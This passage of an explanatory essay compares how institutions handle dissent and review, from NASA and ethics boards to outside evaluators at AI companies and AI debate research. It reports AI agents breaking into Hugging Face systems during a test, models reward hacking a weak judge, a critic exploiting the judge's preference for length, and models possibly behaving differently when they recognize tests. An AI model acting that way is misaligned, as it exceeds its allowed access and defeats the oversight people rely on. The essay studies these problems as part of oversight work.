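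If the two sides of a dispute at NASA ask for a review, they write a joint account of the facts they agree on, their different positions and the reasons for each. They take it up both chains of command, as far as the head of the agency if necessary. The decision goes into the project's records. The joint account resembles the written comparison that Team B and the CIA never produced, and it stops a manager from weakening the dissenter's case when presenting it.

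In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the space shuttle *Discovery* in July because they thought foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter in the International Space Station until it was rescued, so the launch risked the vehicle more than the people. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal further, because they accepted that the crew had a refuge. *Discovery* launched on 4 July and returned safely.

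The safe return does not prove Griffin right, just as finding bin Laden did not prove the red team wrong. But everyone knew exactly which part worried the objectors, what Griffin was willing to risk, and why he thought the crew would survive. Very few dissenters rank as high as those two officials, however, and an engineer in Rocha's position still has to decide whether to send the email.

### The EPA letter

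Some staff object outside the official routes. In June 2025 employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "declaration of dissent" addressed to its head, Lee Zeldin. They accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, dismantling its research office and promoting a culture of fear. More than 170 signed by name at first, and about 100 others signed anonymously.

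On 3 July the agency suspended about 140 of the signers with pay while it investigated them. It said it had "zero tolerance" for career officials who undermined the administration's agenda, and it later fired several of the signers. They said they had a constitutional right to speak as private citizens, but the agency objected that they had used their official titles.

The EPA already had a procedure for differing scientific opinions, but it is better suited to disputes over questions such as the safe level of a chemical than to a protest against the agency's whole direction. The signers wanted the public to hear them, and the suspensions gave the letter far more publicity. But those who signed by name were easy to identify and had none of the protections of an official channel.

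A State Department employee would have to submit such a letter for review before publishing it. The department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised in September, requires this for personal statements about current foreign policy. Reviewers have 15 working days for an ordinary article and two for most social media posts, and in rare cases the department can prohibit publication. Messages to the internal dissent channel are exempt.

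## What separates the effective cases from the ritual ones

The EPA already had a procedure for scientific disagreement when its staff published their letter, so having a channel doesn't reliably show that objections count. The table compares the main human cases on the five questions about appointment, duty, access, answers and feedback.

| Case | Who appoints the objector? | Must they object? | What can they see? | Must anyone answer? | Does anyone learn who was right? | Best evidence of effect |
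|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter of the Faith (1917 rules) | The pope, or the local bishop | Must examine every cause, may concede points | The whole record | The candidate's advocate, in writing | No | Beatifications rose after 1983, but other rules changed too |
| Opposing lawyers | The client, the state or a judge | Yes, for their client | Much of the other side's evidence | The judge rules, but juries give no reasons | Sometimes, on appeal | In Philadelphia, public defenders cut life sentences by about 62% |
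| Surveillance court's outside advisers | The judges | No | Secret material on issues the court picks | The judge, with reasons | Rarely | Helped defeat the FBI's search procedures in 2018 |
| US research ethics boards | A research institution or a company | No | What the applicant sends | Researchers must satisfy the board | Rarely, mostly after a disaster | One of three boards approved GAO's dangerous fake study |
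| Israel's control department | Military intelligence | Yes, in papers on estimates it picks | The service's reports and debates | No | When events settle it | Good forecast on Lebanon, ignored warnings in 2023 |
| Team B | The CIA director | Organizers chose known critics | The secret evidence | No | Yes, after the Cold War | Most of its criticisms proved wrong |
| Dissent Channel | Nobody, staff volunteer | No | What their jobs show them | Yes, but the policy can go ahead first | No routine check known | A handful of messages affected policy, by one estimate |
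| Nuclear regulator's differing opinions | Nobody, staff volunteer | No | What their jobs show them | Yes, with reasons and an appeal | Unclear | Peck lost, after a panel examined his argument |
| NASA's formal dissent | NASA, in a separate chain of command | No | Technical evidence, set out in a joint account | Yes, on the record | Partly, from later flights | Objectors lost in 2006, but the reasons were explicit |

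None of this evidence compares decisions made with an objector to similar decisions made without one. Even in Philadelphia, both groups of defendants had lawyers. Also, five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so nine cases are too few to separate their effects.

The surveillance court's advisers, Michael Peck and the two NASA officials could all examine the relevant evidence. Somebody had to reply to them, and they all got a reasoned response to a specific objection. Only the advisers won. A review becomes a ritual when no objection, however good, would change the decision. A lost objection does not make it one, because an objector who always won would be making the decision.

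### Why review turns into ritual

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations often adopt a procedure because others expect it of them. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can judge what a school has done for its pupils. Schools and hospitals therefore survive partly by having the departments, credentials and procedures that people expect them to have. Whether or not these work, they bring in money and trust and protect against claims of negligence.

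When a procedure gets in the way of the work, the organization would lose legitimacy by dropping it, but enforcing it strictly would cause delays and put every failure on record. So managers keep the procedure but let staff work around it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. The managers stop collecting figures on results, inspect as little as possible, and rely on a "logic of confidence", the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith. Outside bodies often accept the same assumption because checking is disruptive for them too.

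The ethics board that approved GAO's fake study had trusted its members' professional credentials, ProPublica reported. Health officials told GAO's Gregory Kutz that their approval of a company's ethics promise was not a meaningful protection against manipulation. The head of the office responsible acknowledged that the approval could still make a company look credible.

On this theory, review is most likely to become ritual where an institution needs to be seen to have it and nobody can easily tell whether it works. That describes ethics boards better than a shuttle launch. It does not explain Israel's failure in 2023 very well, because politics and a shared belief about Hamas mattered more. Meyer and Rowan offered their propositions for others to test and took no position on whether decoupling is bad for society overall. They thought ceremony could commit people to making things work behind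 the scenes.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the spread of auditing from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. According to *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, a case study of his work published by REF, Britain's assessment of university research, Power found that value-for-money audits were supposed to examine whether policies worked but tended to examine costs and easily measured outputs. Similarly, inspecting an ethics board's minutes gives the board a reason to improve the minutes, even if its decisions stay the same.

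Reviewers can also check a document without examining the work behind it. In journal peer review, outside researchers criticize a paper before an editor decides whether to publish it, but they usually see only the manuscript. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of research by AI systems, cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. Many of the other results may be correct, but the journal's approval did not mean that an outsider could check them.

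*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) discusses criticisms that Power's book concentrated on Britain, lacked a mechanism, and tended to pick cases where the effect had already appeared. The table above has a similar weakness, since several of its cases came to public attention through scandals and disasters. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) concluded that auditing does not inherently undermine what an organization values and may even help. The Carter Page case supports this conclusion, because the written applications gave investigators something to check.

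### What each feature costs

Independence protects an objector from people who want quick approval, such as the sponsors who pay commercial ethics boards. But it can also limit the objector's access to information. Israel's control department can search its service's files because it belongs to the service, while the surveillance court's outside advisers have much narrower access. Antonio Cerri, the first permanent Promoter of the Faith, had a legal right to the whole record. Such a right reduces the problem, but colleagues can still decline to tell an outsider where to look.

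Separate organizations can also make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that a panel of nine AI judges shared so many errors that it was worth about two independent votes. A standard formula shows why adding more of them would hardly help. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at about *r* = 0.44 are worth only two independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand would be worth only about 2.3. Human institutions also make correlated errors, as Israel's two agencies analysing Gaza showed in 2023.

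A duty to object guarantees that someone speaks, but people discount an objector who always objects. Catholic Answers' *Devil's Advocate* describes the promoter's duty as writing down every possible argument against a candidate, even slight ones. Noval's version seems better because the promoter could concede points, so an objection still carried some information.

Keeping a dissenter's title without the duty to dissent achieves little. Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day 'devil's advocate' in the process of canonization* (2024) says the current promoter has the same function as the old devil's advocate, but the 1983 law gives him a vote and no explicit duty to oppose.

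A permanent objector has time to learn the subject and build a record, but colleagues can come to ignore them. A temporary team, like the one that reviewed the evidence on bin Laden, gets a fresher hearing but must rely more on files other people assembled. An institution could keep a small permanent staff with access to everything and bring in new people to argue particular cases.

The duty to answer is the easiest of the five features to add and the easiest to turn into a ritual. Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that an office required to reply will learn to produce acceptable replies. A reply is more useful when it has to address a specific claim and someone other than the decision-maker can reject it, as the head of the Open Forum could at the State Department. It is also more useful before the decision, because afterward it can only explain what was decided.

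A veto gives the objector more power, since the decider cannot proceed without satisfying them. But it also makes the objector responsible for the result, which can encourage the delays that critics of ethics boards describe. An objector who fears the consequences of stopping a major project may also save the veto for extreme cases and let smaller problems through. NASA's rules avoid some of these problems by sending a dispute to a more senior manager, who must take responsibility for the decision, but this works only if that manager has not already promised a launch date.

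Feedback could help objectors learn from their mistakes and deciders learn whom to trust, but the little experimental evidence is discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled five comparisons involving 616 journal reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback had no effect on the quality of reviews, though the results varied a lot. The feedback in those trials was the editor's rating of the review, and nobody told the reviewers whether their objections had turned out to be right. That kind of feedback could have helped Kashi or George Ball's colleagues.

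Keeping score can also be unfair to people who warn about rare disasters. A few cases a year are not enough to distinguish skill from luck. Objectors who expect to be scored may resort to vague predictions, as intelligence analysts already do.

### Four ways to measure an objector's effect

Observers can see the disasters that follow an approval but not the ones an objector prevented. A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, since applicants may be submitting good proposals because they expect scrutiny, or the reviewers may be approving everything.

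The simplest measure is how often review changes a decision. It is better than counting refusals, which would miss most of the changes prompted by the surveillance court's questions. The count should include withdrawn proposals and separate important changes from minor edits to a consent form. It still would not show whether the changes were improvements, or how many bad proposals were never submitted.

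#### Planted errors

An institution can test detection directly by submitting proposals with known flaws. Suppose an ethics board receives 20 fake proposals, each with one serious flaw, and catches 14. Its estimated detection rate, *p*, is 14/20, or 70%. One standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *n* is the number of proposals and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

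This gives 0.67 ± 0.19, or about 48% to 85%. Catching 140 out of 200 would narrow the range to 63–76%. If a second board caught 10 of the 20, the gap of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 30 points, too large to tell which board was better. In GAO's test, two of three boards did not approve the study, which gives an interval of 21% to 94%.

Even a rough detection rate helps to interpret a low rejection rate. Suppose the board rejects 2% of its real proposals, all for good reason. If it catches 70% of flawed proposals, then about 2.9% of all proposals were flawed (2/0.7) and it approved 0.9% that it should have rejected. If it catches only 10%, then 20% of all proposals were flawed and it approved 18% that it should have rejected. The board is doing a decent job in the first case and is close to a rubber stamp in the second.

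Human reviewers do badly on such tests. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, and training made little difference. But finding errors was linked to recommending rejection. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted its biased randomization, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not.

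Interpreting a detection rate also requires a count of false alarms, because a board could catch every fake proposal by rejecting everything. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were correct.

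The choice of errors also matters. The AI systems caught Litvak's first set so easily that he made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. Together, the 11 systems on his leaderboard then caught 93 of 100 errors. If all the errors had been equally hard and the systems had missed them independently, fewer than one in 5,000 would have escaped all 11. The seven that escaped were all deletions. The surveillance court's judges had the same difficulty with the omissions in the Page applications.

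Testers can save effort by planting several errors in one document, but a blatant error might distract reviewers from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which placed four errors in each paper, found no clear sign of this. AI reviewers detected 45% of errors when the worst of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was merely clear, a difference that could be due to chance. The test could not show whether the mere presence of other errors affects detection, because every paper had them.

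Reviewers' opinions of a conclusion can also affect how many errors they find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a report on a medical trial. The versions were identical except that the main result was positive in one and showed no difference in the other. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no difference. An institution should therefore plant errors in proposals its reviewers are likely to welcome, as well as in ones they are likely to resist.

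Secret tests take up reviewers' time and can damage trust. Meyer and Rowan would expect institutions to avoid them because inspection violates the assumption of good faith. Telling reviewers to expect occasional tests, without saying when, would reduce the deception.

#### Random assignment and before-and-after comparisons

Planting errors tests whether an objector notices problems, but not whether final decisions improve. Random or near-random assignment can test that, as the rotation of lawyers did in Philadelphia. The surveillance court could assign an outside adviser to a random half of its applications and compare how many factual errors later audits find in each half.

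That comparison would miss deterrence, because government lawyers who did not know which applications would get an adviser would prepare all of them more carefully. The court could measure some of this effect by randomly choosing FBI field offices whose applications would get an adviser and telling the offices in advance. It would need enough offices for a meaningful comparison.

Comparing results before and after a reform requires no experiment, but other things often change at the same time, as they did with beatifications. An organization could reduce this problem by introducing an objector in different offices on different dates. If decisions improved in each office soon after its objector started, but not in the offices still waiting for one, a general trend would be a less likely explanation.

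## Ethics boards and outside reviewers at AI companies

AI companies usually choose their own critics, decide what to show them and are free to ignore their advice. Google and Axon both set up ethics boards on those terms, and both boards publicly collapsed. Since 2025, some developers have instead let outsiders check particular claims about how dangerous their models are. These reviewers get much better access but still have little power over the companies' decisions.

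### Two boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. The members were to meet four times that year and had no power to stop a product. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. In response, Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

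Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and the company paused the project.

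The Axon board could not veto the drones, and its vote did not stop the announcement. The resignations may have had more effect, although others had also widely criticized the plan. But members can resign only once, and Axon lost the people most willing to object.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) described inviting two reviews as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". One came from its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team, and the other from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models.

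According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the internal team had all the information that the report's writers had. It checked their facts, reanalysed many of the results and wrote a critique. Both sets of reviewers disputed details but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic published the two reviews with the report and added that the report's writers did not endorse every criticism.

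METR had a more serious dispute with Anthropic over a Risk Report from February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields because it understood AI research best. It argued that the model was not close to automating AI research, since the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the tests could no longer settle the question, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

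The key question was whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three employees thought this was likely, and two thought it could already do so. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists what the outside reviewers could see. Anthropic gave them the survey questions, some results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, and an internal review of the report. They could also use an unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. They received only summaries of the conversations with five employees.

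METR's main objections were about what the survey could establish. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have given the same answer, although a 45% chance would be alarming in a report about catastrophe. METR also doubted that employees could judge how AI affected their own work, because software developers in its earlier experiments had judged this unreliably.

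The survey's wording and follow-up could also have biased answers toward lower risk. Its opening line described the survey as a main input for "ruling out" a higher level of risk. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and an employee might feel more pressure in a direct conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 employees below 50% and one non-answer.

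Even a perfect survey that ruled out full automation would not have ruled out the danger. METR argued that AI could greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

According to METR, Anthropic agreed to two changes. METR expected the revised report to disclose the non-answer and to include the word "modest", which the original had left out of its description of the software improvements. In response, METR dropped one significant and one minor criticism but kept its other criticisms of the survey and the argument in its review.

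Even so, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that people had been using the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Those months of use are useful evidence, but they were available only because Anthropic had released the model before the review was finished, so a review that depends on such evidence comes too late to prevent a bad release.

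Anthropic made bigger changes to a second report, on the risk that the same model might secretly sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows that METR sent Anthropic its draft review on 25 February and Anthropic returned a revised report within a week. METR then removed two significant criticisms and six minor ones. It kept its main objection, that the model might recognize artificial tests and behave differently in them.

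Anthropic wrote the reports, chose which criticisms to act on, and could veto the publication of either METR review. It didn't use the veto, and METR has said it wants future agreements to allow only redactions. METR published both an original and an updated review, so there is a public record of what it objected to before Anthropic made changes.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's policy requires a third party to review a report only if the model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the report is heavily redacted. In April 2026 Anthropic also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 Risk Report when the writer Zvi Mowshowitz examined it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR did review part of the August report, under a separate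 arrangement with Anthropic.

### The reviewers' later findings

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models Anthropic had in mid-July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had mostly disputed the quality of the evidence in the spring, but now it also questioned Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold.

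Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where it interviewed staff and had data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but that estimate was also very uncertain.

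Staff told METR that most of this research still used AI as an assistant and that few contributions were fully autonomous. This supports METR's argument in the spring that AI could speed up research before it could replace researchers. The November estimate does not show that Opus 4.6 was dangerous, because it also covers later models.

METR was also consistently sceptical of employee surveys, which gives readers more reason to trust its objections. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, and METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. It had been just as sceptical in the spring, when the employees' answers were reassuring.

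However, readers have to take much of the November assessment on trust. The nonprofit METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions in general terms.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The concern about helping other developers is legitimate, because publishing the details would increase the risk under review, but withholding them also suits the company's business.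 A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgment without publishing anything more, provided it did not rely on METR's analysis.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers used to see a model mainly in the weeks before its release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has supported pre-release tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In July 2026, during an internal test, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published independent investigations of the break-in in August. By early October, METR was also investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

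Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an evaluation group, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. But the point about timing is sound, since a test shortly before release cannot prevent something that happens months earlier.

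On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Because the accord is voluntary, each company keeps much of the choice over who that is and what they may see. Illinois has instead put the duty in statute with an AI audit law.

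The first agreements followed within about two months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, sets out the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo on 16 November.

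| Company and evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with office space, company hardware and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto over findings on risk; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Anthropic and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Review of the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |
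| OpenAI and Apollo | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because each evaluator gets access only to what its assessment needs.

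METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two companies promised. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, so giving up the veto was a real concession. But the November assessment did not result from the pledge, since McCandlish wrote that the work was separate and began well before it. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run into 2027. By December 2026 the companies had started to carry out their promises, but the main test will be whether they let evaluators publish a finding that embarrasses them.

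None of these agreements, as reported, lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Unlike a research ethics board, an embedded evaluator can only report what it finds and hope that directors, governments or the public respond.

How outside evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the nonprofit takes no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access and computing credits. Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Like a commercial ethics board, Accenture has a reason to keep its client happy. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with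 the companies they assess.

### Staff who object

Employees know where the problems are, but their jobs depend on the company. Some have objected publicly, as in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. Amodei called for slower development in an essay two months later, after researchers had left Anthropic and warned of threats to human existence. The essay does not show which of these objections, if any, influenced him.

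California has given some of these employees legal protection since January 2026. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids developers from punishing staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also let these staff report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation. The work in question can continue during the investigation, as it can when someone uses the State Department's channel.

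Outside evaluators are not on the law's list of protected recipients. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors.

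Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the dispute could affect the new evaluations either way. Under Apollo's agreement, its team may not publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, but that helps only if an employee is willing to raise the problem with Apollo.

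## AI systems assigned to argue against each other

The human evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can read only a small part of what a large AI system produces, and they may be unable to judge some of it, such as a long proof or a complicated program. AI debate is a proposed way to help them, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. It resembles a trial, except that the debaters have no clients and argue to win because training rewarded them for winning.

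### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the procedure while they were at OpenAI:

1. Two AI systems, which can be copies of one model, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

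"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to hear only enough to settle the last disputed point, not everything about both places. If the first debater drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii instead, they lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

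During training, the objector teaches the system which answers survive criticism. Afterward, the system can answer without a debate.

The method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy because an equally able opponent would expose any falsehood. Otherwise, the same training produces skilled liars. Irving and his co-authors treated the assumption as a question for experiments.

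### What a weak judge could decide in theory

A completed sudoku is hard to find but easy to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions can be backed by evidence short enough to check quickly. A single honest adviser can help a judge with any problem in NP by supplying that evidence. Irving and colleagues showed that debate could in theory help a judge with any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

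Debate can help a judge evaluate claims they could not check alone, such as a count of the prime numbers below one million. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose a debater claims there are 78,500. The debater must say how many lie in each half of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits it again, and after about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that one number for primality, instead of testing a million.

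*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for the problems debate can decide, the number of steps a judge must examine grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Doubling the size of the problem therefore adds only a fixed number of steps.

These proofs assume that the debaters play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. The 2018 proposal described the proofs as analogies. In its only experiment, a simple one, the judge was an image classifier that could see just six pixels of a handwritten digit. When debaters chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them.

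### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that when people played both the debaters and the judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

Suppose a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into 100 plausible steps. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but not which step fails. The rules require pointing to a particular step, and a guess has a 1% chance of being right. The honest debater then seems to the judge to have no answer. This could not happen in the prime-counting debate, because the opponent could recount each half.

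*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to find the error. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. A prover can no longer benefit from making an argument too complicated to check, because the estimator can assign low probabilities and the prover can't show which are unreasonable.

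Some correct arguments also lose. A true claim might depend on 100 independent steps. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90% chance. At 99% per step, the chance falls to 37%. The verdict would then depend on a difference that a human judge can't reliably detect.

The proof therefore guarantees a win for an honest prover only if the argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. A program that passes many overlapping tests may meet this condition, since no single test decides the conclusion. When the condition fails, an honest estimator can still beat a false argument on average. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability that had undermined its main theorem. Nobody yet knows how many of the questions people care about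 have stable arguments.

### Does debate help the judge?

Early experiments with language models often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Some of that benefit may have come from debaters quoting the text, regardless of how well they argued.

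Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Debate did better on every task when the consultant's answer was assigned at random. But such a consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time, which makes it easy to beat. When judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than having the judges answer on their own.

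*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. A "proposer" model wrote and defended its own solution, and in the debates a critic could agree or disagree with it. Weaker models acted as judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles.

In three of five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. The judges mostly got better at rejecting incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no detectable difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked its points instead of just summarizing them. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked the work much less often when a critic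 was involved, so an objector can make a decider less careful. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but an institution could test for both conditions before relying on an AI critic.

In these tests, a single critique provided most of the benefit, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. That is useful to anyone paying for the computing time, but it doesn't show whether longer debates would be more useful in training, which was the original purpose of these debates.

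#### Debate used in training

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that purpose at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. When the judge worked alone, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which is called reward hacking. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

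In other runs, a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an automatic answer checker. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters more in practice than the small gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real problem. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless rules restrain them. Courts need rules for lawyers for much the same reason.

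#### Human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

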